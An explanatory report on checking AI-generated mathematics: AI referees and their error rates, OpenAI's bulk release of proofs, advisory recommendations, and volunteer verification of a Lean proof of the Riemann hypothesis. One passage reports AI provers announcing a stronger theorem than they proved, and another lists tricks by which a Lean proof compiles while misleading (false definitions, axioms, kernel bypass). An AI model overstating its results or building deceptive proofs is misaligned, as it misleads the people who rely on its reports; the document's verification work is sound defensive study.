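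Volunteer checking also depends on the problems staying interesting. When OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof and its importance in a companion paper. A proof about a minor problem can't be expected to get that much attention. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because AI now can, and Tao has stepped back from the site to concentrate on other work. If other experts do the same, fewer people will be available to assess a growing number of claims.

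Specialist referees are better able to find an error like the missing "almost" in problem 5, because finding it requires close reading by someone who knows the theory. A large group of volunteers is more likely to include someone who remembers a paper from 1977. Nobody knows how many errors either method misses, because no independent group has checked everything that passed.

A journal could use both methods in order, first posting each claimed solution publicly for a week to ask only whether the result is already known and whether the problem is stated correctly, then sending the claims that pass to paid referees. If nine of 13 problems already had solutions, as in the DeepMind search, the week of public checking would save about 110 hours of refereeing at 12 hours per claim.

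## Language models as referees of mathematics

Expert checking takes roughly 12 hours per claim, so editors will be tempted to have a language model read each proof first. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that many mathematicians already ask a model to check their own drafts, and that models miss many errors and report some that do not exist. Editors who want to use a model as a referee need to know how often it makes each kind of mistake.

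### How an AI referee works

The simplest AI referee is a single request, in which a model reads the whole proof and lists its mistakes. This plain judging gets harder as proofs get longer, because the model has to keep track of every assumption at once. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, split the job into four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks. Each block states its assumptions and conclusion and gives the argument between them in ordinary language. The model also compares the blocks with the original, since a rewrite can silently repair a mistake.
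2. The model checks one block at a time, assuming that any other result the block relies on is correct.
3. The model goes through the objections and drops those that are trivial or that only the rewriting caused.
4. The procedure runs several times, and the objections from all the runs go into one list.

The method is called pseudo-formalization because its blocks resemble the lemmas in a Lean file. No proof kernel checks the blocks, so the verdict still depends on a language model's judgment.

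In one olympiad solution, an early block showed that a set S never contains both a number and its negative. A later block treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is much easier to miss when a page of algebra separates the two statements than when they are side by side.

Splitting up a proof does not help on its own. When Barkallah and colleagues removed the third step of their method, it did worse than plain judging. A model that saw each step of a solution without the rest did even worse.

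### Precision and recall

An AI referee's recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its objections that are correct. Suppose a proof contains four errors, and the referee raises five objections, three of them correct. Its recall is 75% (3/4) and its precision is 60% (3/5). A second run repeats the three correct objections, finds the fourth error and adds three new false alarms. The combined list has nine objections, four of them correct, so recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 44%.

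Combining runs is risky for an editor who rejects any paper that draws an objection. If each run has an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a correct proof, eight runs have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of raising at least one.

### Sixteen refereed proofs

Measuring precision and recall requires knowing where the errors are. Barkallah and colleagues used AI solutions from First Proof's second batch, for which expert referees had described the errors in detail. They left out one system whose proofs had too many errors, and kept only solutions that the referees agreed either needed major revisions or were essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs, with 24 different errors, and three correct ones.

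| | Precision, one run | Recall, one run | Recall, several runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judging | 0.76 | 0.54 | about the same |
| Pseudo-formalization | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Plain judging found about 13 of the 24 errors, and pseudo-formalization found about 16 in one run and 17 in several. About a quarter of each method's objections matched nothing the referees had reported. A lead of three or four errors on 16 proofs is small, and dropping the proofs on which referees disagreed probably made the test easier. The test also had only three correct proofs, far too few to show how often the method would reject correct ones.

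A larger test on research papers went less well. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later announced corrections, with 109 known errors in total. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed about 40% of those errors after eight runs. They also produced several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never mentioned, so the precision is unknown.

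### Limiting false rejections

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) note that when correct proofs are rare, rejecting one is a serious loss for an editor. They therefore cap the share of correct proofs that the AI referee may reject, say at 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. Their system, OSVerify, uses one model, the proposer, to find possible errors and another, the validator, to check them. The proposer reads the whole proof, then smaller and smaller pieces of it, and lists anything that might be wrong. The validator takes one suspected error at a time and judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of those 16 judgments are "serious" for any one error.

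Nie and colleagues tested this on 94 human and AI solutions to First Proof problems, of which 35 were correct. They deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. Their formula for the experts' workload uses the base rate b, the share r of wrong proofs that the screen rejects, and the share f of correct proofs that it rejects. For each correct proof they find, the experts have to read

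1 + (1 − b)(1 − r) / (b(1 − f))

proofs. The table applies the formula to the test results for one of the models, with f at 5% for the three screens and the two base rates used earlier for editors' piles.

| Screen | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs read per correct one, base rate 2% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50 | 1.67 |
| 16 plain judgements | 35.9% | 34 | 1.45 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 23 | 1.29 |
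| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62.3% | 20 | 1.26 |

If an expert takes 12 hours to check a proof, OSVerify would cut the work of finding one correct proof from 600 hours to about 270 in the pile where 2% of proofs are correct. It would save much less in the pile where 60% are correct, because experts spend little time on wrong proofs there.

These figures are somewhat too favorable, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection cutoff using the same proofs they tested it on. The test also included only 35 correct proofs, so a 5% limit on false rejections allowed at most one. In a fairer test on competition problems, they chose the cutoff using a separate set of solutions, and OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 wrong ones.

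The validator can also be added to other AI referees. On a set of 200 competition solutions, pseudo-formalization could not reject any wrong solutions without also rejecting a correct one. With the validator added, it rejected 92.6% of the wrong solutions and no correct ones. Human experts had labelled 42 of the 200 solutions correct, but Nie and colleagues found that five of those were wrong, including one that cited a theorem that does not exist.

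### OSVerify on research papers

The most impressive results for OSVerify come from its makers, who chose which cases to report. They ran it on eleven OpenAI preprints, each about a central problem in its field, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. But the main conclusions of all eleven papers survived revision, so an editor who rejected every paper with a confirmed error would have rejected them all despite their sound main results.

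The errors were more serious in a proof of Joel Kamnitzer's conjecture that two bases constructed in different ways are the same. Liu, a Stanford mathematician who helped develop OSVerify, describes the case in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the repaired version.

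Another case concerns the Manin constant, a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves. Mathematicians had conjectured for more than 50 years that it is always 1. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) proved this with the help of AI in *On The Manin Constant* and document the checking in an appendix. They ran twelve independent checks on a draft, using Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found a false statement that affected three places and suggested a repair. The false statement was that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, but the equation of such a curve can itself contain irrational numbers. After the repair, OSVerify running on GPT-6 Astra found nothing more.

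### Twelve misses in a row

If each check independently missed an error 30% of the time, the chance of twelve misses in a row would be 0.3¹², or about 1 in 2 million. People are more likely to write up a draft whose error got past twelve checks than one whose error was caught, but that selection can't plausibly explain something so improbable, so the checks probably tended to miss the same errors.

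Shared blind spots can make repeated checks much less useful without changing the average miss rate of a single check. Suppose that one error in five is of a kind that no check detects, and that each check misses 12.5% of the others. The average miss rate is still 30%. The table compares this case with one where misses are independent, for a draft that has a 50% chance of containing an error before any checks, assuming no false alarms.

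| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one check misses an error | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that twelve checks all miss it | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 5 |
| Chance of an error after one clean check | 23% | 23% |
| Chance of an error after twelve clean checks | 1 in 2 million | 17% |

If the checks share a blind spot, the first clean check lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 23%, and eleven more clean checks lower it only to 17%.

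The experiments also suggest that repeating plain judgements adds little. Nie and colleagues raised the number of judgements per proof from 16 to 64 while keeping the 5% limit on false rejections. The screen still rejected 35.6% of wrong First Proof solutions, and its rejection rate for wrong solutions to competition problems fell from 41.4% to 39.7%. Extra runs of plain judging also revealed almost nothing new in the 16 refereed proofs.

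Using a different company's model does not remove the problem, since both GPT-6 Astra and Claude passed the Manin draft. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument. He finds their objections often save him time, but he does not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

Asking narrower questions seems to help more than asking again. OSVerify caught the Manin error using an older model than the one that missed it, probably because it had to examine the proof piece by piece. This is one example, not a controlled comparison, and OSVerify must miss some errors too. An editor who can run a second AI check should still choose one that works differently from the first.

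### Counterexamples in arXiv papers

In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' group blog Proofs and Prompts, Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a survey he took part in that looked for false theorems instead of faulty proofs. The team asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for an explicit counterexample to each, meaning a case that meets the theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. A further step verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. The survey covered 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 and 137 from August and September 2026.

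| Result | Before August 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% (234 papers) | 60.6% (83) |
| Edge: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% (183) | 21.9% (30) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% (200) | 16.1% (22) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% (39) | 1.5% (2) |

Some counterexamples are edge cases, as in the Erdős problem whose wording failed to exclude the number 1. These rarely undermine a paper, but in the older papers they were nearly as common as minor errors.

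The fall in major errors depends on only two recent papers. If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The rise in papers with no counterexample involves many more papers, so it is much better evidence that something changed.

Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason for the drop is that authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds, and colleagues have told him they do this. He also suggests that newer papers contain more AI-written arguments, in which a model may have more trouble finding errors. Over a quarter of the papers posted in August and September acknowledged using AI. If a quarter of authors had removed every major error and the others had changed nothing, the rate would have fallen only to about 4.5%. So either many more authors check with AI than acknowledge it, or something else contributed, such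 as a different mix of subjects or luck.

The survey cannot show that recent papers are correct. A true theorem with a broken proof has no counterexample, so it falls in the first row of the table. If authors check their drafts with models like GPT-6.1 Sol, they remove the errors such models can find and leave the others, so the measured error rate would fall faster than the real one.

### When an AI referee should reject a paper

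An editor can let an AI referee reject papers when few of the submissions are correct. If the referee performed as OSVerify did on the First Proof solutions, screening 1,000 papers from the pile in which 2% are correct would reject 568 wrong papers and one correct one. The AI referee should still have to identify the error, and the author should be able to respond. That is fairer than the letter Fukui received, which didn't identify an error.

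In the 60% pile, the same screen would reject 232 wrong papers and 30 correct ones. About one rejection in nine would be a mistake, so the AI referee should only order the queue there. It should usually put papers with objections first, because a specific objection takes much less time to check than a whole proof. If a person needs half an hour to check each objection, all 262 would take 131 hours. This could save up to 30 correct papers from rejection, at a little over four hours of checking per paper saved. Papers whose objections turn out to be wrong would go back into the queue for an ordinary reading.

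A person can realistically check an objection in half an hour if it gives a counterexample, points out that a cited paper does not contain the result, or says that the theorem proved is weaker than the one announced. AI provers make this last mistake too. Chi, Liu and Nie write that their agents first announced a proof of the whole Manin conjecture when they had proved only a weaker statement. A complaint that some step lacks justification can take days to settle, as First Proof's referees found, and an editor should send it to the author instead of treating it as grounds for rejection.

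A clean report from an AI referee is not enough to accept a paper, even after many runs. It can justify moving the paper back in the queue for human checking, but only while somebody keeps measuring what the AI referee misses. Idrissi points out that a system may perform differently after an update or on another subject, and that nobody would know without continued independent audits. A journal could measure this by having human referees check a random sample of the papers that passed, without seeing the AI reports.

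### Who should pay for false alarms

False alarms take much more work to answer than to produce. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper and uses less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance. If a quarter of the objections are false, as in the test on 16 proofs, somebody who knows the subject has to work out which ones.

Before submission, the author should review the language model's objections, since the author knows the argument best and can dismiss a bad objection fastest. In Proofs and Prompts, Gehrunger gives the same advice and also recommends checking older papers. Journals could pay to run the model for authors who have no subscription, much as ICLR offered its authors free feedback.

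After submission, the journal should have an editor or referee confirm each serious objection its AI referee raises before the author has to respond. The journal decides how strict the AI referee is. If authors had to answer every objection, false alarms would take up their time instead of the journal's, and the journal would probably make the AI referee too strict.

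## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: releasing more than anyone can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results without submitting them to a journal, leaving mathematicians to work out which ones to read. A journal can reject papers or use an AI referee to rank them, but neither helps when results are released this way. OpenAI's earlier releases that year were much smaller and came with more checking, and by the end of October it was trying another approach.

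### One proof in May, ten in August

The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May an OpenAI model disproved this. The announcement, quoted in tedsanders's forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, describes arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

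OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the proof and published their reactions, according to *an openai model solved famous math* (2026). Nine experts wrote the companion paper. By August OpenAI had listed five follow-up papers, including one showing that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers.

The second release came on 1 August, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). It contained ten results on long-standing problems, including new limits on how densely balls can be packed in high dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized every argument in Lean. The company estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000.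 It credited the mathematics to its system but wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness".

Each result had a Lean proof, so outside experts could concentrate on whether the formal statements were the right ones and whether the results mattered. With only ten results, they could do this for all of them. But the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

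### What OpenAI released on 6 October

On 21 September OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a model in training since 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI released the proofs 15 days later, as 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in a public GitHub repository.

OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%, by Leech and colleagues' count. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, and the rest were general proofs. First Proof estimated 12 hours per solution. At that rate, reading all 722 manuscripts would take about 8,700 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. The total must be higher, because First Proof's solutions were short and one of OpenAI's papers is 199 pages long.

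Published counts disagree on how much of the release was formalized. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports 300 main results formalized out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%, and Leech and colleagues also give 42%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports 162 of 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The lower figure may count problems rather than manuscripts, since 162 is 44% of the 372 problems, which is close to the other sources' 42%. It is also a day older, and OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalizations. On any of these counts, most of the release had no Lean proof.

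In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) sorted part of the release by subject and marked which results had been formalized. He quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results, an expert could do this quickly. The 199-page paper proves a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function involved. This makes it one of the quickest important results in the collection to confirm.

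### Errors and revisions

OpenAI published rules for revising the papers and a public history of changes. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts.

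Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the figure includes only errors people found in the first four days. OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it checked, though none overturned a main conclusion.

The withdrawals are also a reason to check a manuscript before the ones that depend on it. Someone who started with the faulty paper would not have needed to check the two dependent papers, which could have taken 24 hours at 12 hours each.

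Other chains in the release are more important. OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions presents a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other papers from the same release. If each of the three has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole proof holds is 0.9³, or about 73%. A reader should start with the two supporting papers, because an error in either would leave the result without a proof.

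### Why the number of failures matters

This time OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, approximately 4,000 according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Readers need this figure to judge how far to trust an unformalized paper, because every failed attempt is another chance for a wrong proof to be mistaken for a correct one.

Suppose the company's own checks let through a convincing but wrong proof for 1% (an invented figure) of the problems the model failed to solve. The same 372 results could then deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how many problems it failed to solve.

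| Problems tried | Results released | Wrong results among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 372 | fewer than 1 | over 99% |
| 4,000 | 372 | about 37 | 90% |
| 20,000 | 372 | about 198 | 47% |

The papers and the checks are equally good in every row. All that changes is how many failures the checks had to catch.

The number of failures matters much less for a formalized result, because Lean is no more likely to accept an invalid proof after the model has failed elsewhere. Wrong results would therefore be concentrated among those without Lean proofs. If all 37 wrong results in the middle row were among the 58% without Lean proofs, about one in six of that group would be wrong, and the 90% average would overstate how many are correct.

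Counting failed attempts also raises the estimate of the computing used per released result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the total per released result was nearly eleven times as much, equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

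The total is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI picked the problems. Solving 372 out of 4,000 is a 9% success rate, but Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement reported 45%. A model that does well on one list of open problems can do much worse on a longer or harder one, so neither rate is much use for predicting success on a new problem unless the reader knows which list that problem resembles.

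### The advisory group's recommendations

Before the October release, OpenAI sought advice from several mathematicians and approached them about forming an external board. They decided to set up an independent group instead, known as AGMAI and hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), a blog post defending the group's independence, Hairer adds that members signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from the obvious duty of confidentiality.

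The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, says "a clear plurality of respondents" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than a majority, and the people who answered an online form may not represent the whole field.

AGMAI begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of the document is for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. The group set out detailed rules for results that nobody yet understands. OpenAI said it had drawn on these rules, and the table compares them with what the company did a week later.

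| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused; called continued testing important |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released the proofs 15 days after announcing that it had them |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write each proof up as a readable, conventional paper | Promised better exposition in future releases |
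| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with a record of changes; said it was exploring alternatives |
| Give the model's name, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost for every result | Called it "an internal frontier model"; gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results and an average for computing |
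| Formalize as many proofs as possible and state the status of the rest | Formalized about 42% and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the approximate number of problems tried |
| Fund work on understanding the results, with independent non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

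OpenAI did best on those of AGMAI's requests that it could meet by uploading more files. It did worst on readability and citation, which would have saved readers the most time. A week was too short to rewrite 722 papers by hand, but AGMAI had asked only for the best that a language model could do. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found most of the papers hard to read even for experts. His co-blogger Fortnow used Claude to produce a clearer version of one of the most important papers, on the Unique Games Conjecture. Since an outsider could do this with a public model, OpenAI could have done it for every paper before release.

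In *Community and Company*, the mathematician Huiberts argues that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of which steps are new and which are already known. For example, she and a co-author wrote a clear account of a notoriously opaque subject, mostly using ideas already in the literature, and it remains her most visible paper. They could justify the time only because the paper also improved the known result. If a company publishes the improvement first in an unreadable manuscript, it removes the reward that would have justified writing a readable one.

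The dispute over testing is harder to settle. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's "central premise" while using the group to make the release look legitimate. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI replied to the concern about access by saying it was working to release the model responsibly. Until OpenAI releases it, other researchers can't rerun the problems and have to rely on the company's account of how it got the results.

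### Three results with shepherds

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum physics. It called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", a much more modest description than in August, when it took responsibility for correctness. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand the results. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that OpenAI had already handed the work over. OpenAI treated each result differently, on the shepherds' advice.

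The local smoothing conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. In every dimension, it implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The model found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. OpenAI published the paper and the Lean version together a week later. Experts did not have to certify the argument before it was released, so their main task was to explain it.

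**The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3SAT, the problem of satisfying many three-variable conditions at once, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, ignoring a factor that grows much more slowly. Since log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI again published a paper and a Lean proof, and arranged for Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the work. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, so few people were better qualified to judge its refutation.

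Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Both bounds refute the hypothesis, but anyone who wants to quote the stronger one still has to trust the written argument. People other than the shepherds were also working on the refutation. Within two days, Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with weaker bounds. Computational Complexity recommends starting with O'Donnell's.

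**Quantum chromodynamics** is the theory of the force that binds quarks together, and OpenAI's result concerns whether a mathematically rigorous version of it exists. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the theory, chairs a collaboration to interpret the result. His group has a harder job than readers of the 3SAT proof, who can compare a formal statement with a short, agreed definition. The physicists have to decide whether the object in the theorem is the theory they use.

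AGMAI objected to giving chosen experts a head start. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its request for immediate release on 27 October, in which AGMAI said that understanding should develop in the open "with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean formalization, which by its own account was complete. The request probably concerned the physics result, since the other two papers were already public.

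The 3SAT proof supports AGMAI's position. OpenAI chose three excellent experts, but the most useful simplification came from somebody else, who could write it because he had the paper. Shepherds can still help by making sure at least one competent group reads a result. They could do this just as well after publication, and they would be most useful for papers that nobody else is eager to read.

### Proof as a social process

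The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a more basic objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, retelling it in seminars, simplifying it, generalizing it and using the theorem elsewhere, not just because somebody has written a proof. This process is likely to expose an error. The paper cites Stanisław Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year. Most of those never went through this process.

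De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were arguing against attempts to prove that computer programs are correct. Because such proofs are long and tedious, the three expected that nobody would read them or retell them to a colleague, and that the proofs would never earn the trust mathematicians give a good theorem. De Millo and Lipton returned to this objection in November 2026, after OpenAI's releases.

The objection applies fully to the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Nobody at OpenAI had to understand them, and few outsiders will try, so an error in a paper that no one uses could remain for decades. The objection is weaker for the formalized results, because a proof assistant can now establish that a theorem is true without any human reading the proof. The 1979 paper did not expect this kind of verification to be convincing. But a formal proof may differ from the written one. Gasarch cites work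 by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen arguing that OpenAI's Lean formalization does not correspond to the written proof. If they are right, a mathematician could find a gap in the paper and get no help from knowing that the theorem is true.

None of this means that a company should withhold its results until people understand them. Withholding solutions also takes up mathematicians' time, because they keep working on problems without knowing they are solved. Suppose that 100 of the problems OpenAI had solved by 21 September each had five people working on them for 20 hours a week. In the two weeks before the proofs appeared, those people would have spent 20,000 hours, more than twice the estimate for reading all 722 manuscripts. They would have learned something from the work, but many would have chosen to do something else if they had known the problems were solved.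 Secrecy also delays the later stages that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought essential, since nobody can simplify or apply a proof they have not seen.

AGMAI accepts this and recommends both fast release and support for understanding. Deciding who should supply the hours is harder. At $50 an hour, paying experts to spend 12 hours on each manuscript would cost about $433,000, which a large AI company could easily afford, but the experts would still have to take those 8,700 hours from refereeing, teaching or their own research. So a company that releases hundreds of papers at once should say which ones it most wants checked, starting with unformalized results that other papers depend on, and pay for those readings first.

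## The Riemann hypothesis: seventeen million lines checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis with almost no explanation for human readers, whereas most of OpenAI's October manuscripts had contained a readable argument but no formal proof. By the next afternoon volunteers had confirmed that Alpöge's proof was correct, although nobody had yet written out the argument in readable form.

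### The hypothesis and the release

The Riemann zeta function begins as the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …,

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from the standard estimate, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible control over that error. It keeps the error to not much more than √x. If the number of primes has 30 digits, roughly the first 15 digits of the estimate are then right.

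Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, written with Claude. The files prove five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and others extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), unreleased written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At an hour a page, roughly the pace of First Proof's referees, one person would need about 139 work-years to read them.

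### How a Lean proof can compile and still mislead

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

People often ask only the second question. The toy file below contains three "proofs" that 2 + 2 = 5, and Lean compiles all of them.

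```
def five := 4
theorem wrong_definition : 2 + 2 = five := rfl

axiom trust_me : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem added_axiom : 2 + 2 = 5 := trust_me

theorem unfinished : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
```

The first theorem is true because the file defines "five" as 4. Its proof, `rfl`, works when both sides compute to the same value. The second theorem assumes its own conclusion. The third uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which produces only a warning.

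A standard command, `#print axioms`, lists everything a theorem assumes, so it exposes the second and third tricks. Neither it nor any kernel would detect the first, which only someone who reads the definition of "five" will notice. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven small files, one of them honest. Three had misleading definitions and passed every automated check. The list of axioms exposed two more. The last file made Lean skip its kernel, which was discovered only when a program ran the finished proof through the kernel again.

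Misleading definitions also occur in practice. In *MENTA v6*, posted on Lean's discussion forum in May 2025, González (2025) announced a formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another member, Michael Rothgang, pointed to a line in the code that marked its zeta function as a stub, a stand-in for the real definition.

### The check, step by step

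The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to assume that any AI-generated proof nobody has reviewed may have been built to fool them. The volunteers treated this proof that way. The most detailed public log is by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, the editor-in-chief of a number theory journal. He recorded these times on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

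| Step | What it guards against | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild all 175,187 files | Code that does not compile | 16:43 |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Code that bypassed the kernel | about 18:17 |
| Run nanoda, an independent checker | A bug in Lean's kernel | 19:05 |
| Run con-leche, another independent checker | A bug in Lean's kernel | 21:19 |
| Compare the theorems with the agreed statements | A proof of something else | 21:19 |
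| Run lean4lean, a third independent checker | A bug in Lean's kernel | about 21:55 |

Sutherland compiled the files from source without errors. He also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, because a release could include an altered Mathlib that defines "zeta function" in a way that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a hostile one might interfere with the result. To guard against this, a replay runs the finished proof steps through the kernel again. In the replay, the kernel accepted every file.

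Listing the axioms showed that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones. One treats equivalent statements as equal, one allows picking an element from any non-empty collection, and one allows treating related objects as one object. The list contained no `sorry` or added assumption.

Volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that stated the five theorems, left the proofs blank and imported only Mathlib. For the Riemann hypothesis itself, they used the statement already in Mathlib. A program then confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly those statements.

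Sutherland exported the proof to a 62-gigabyte file of proof steps with no executable code. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language from Lean's kernel, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, another checker, took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads.

Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them only after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and its sibling con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Neither problem was a rejection of the proof, but someone has to know the tools well enough to tell the difference.

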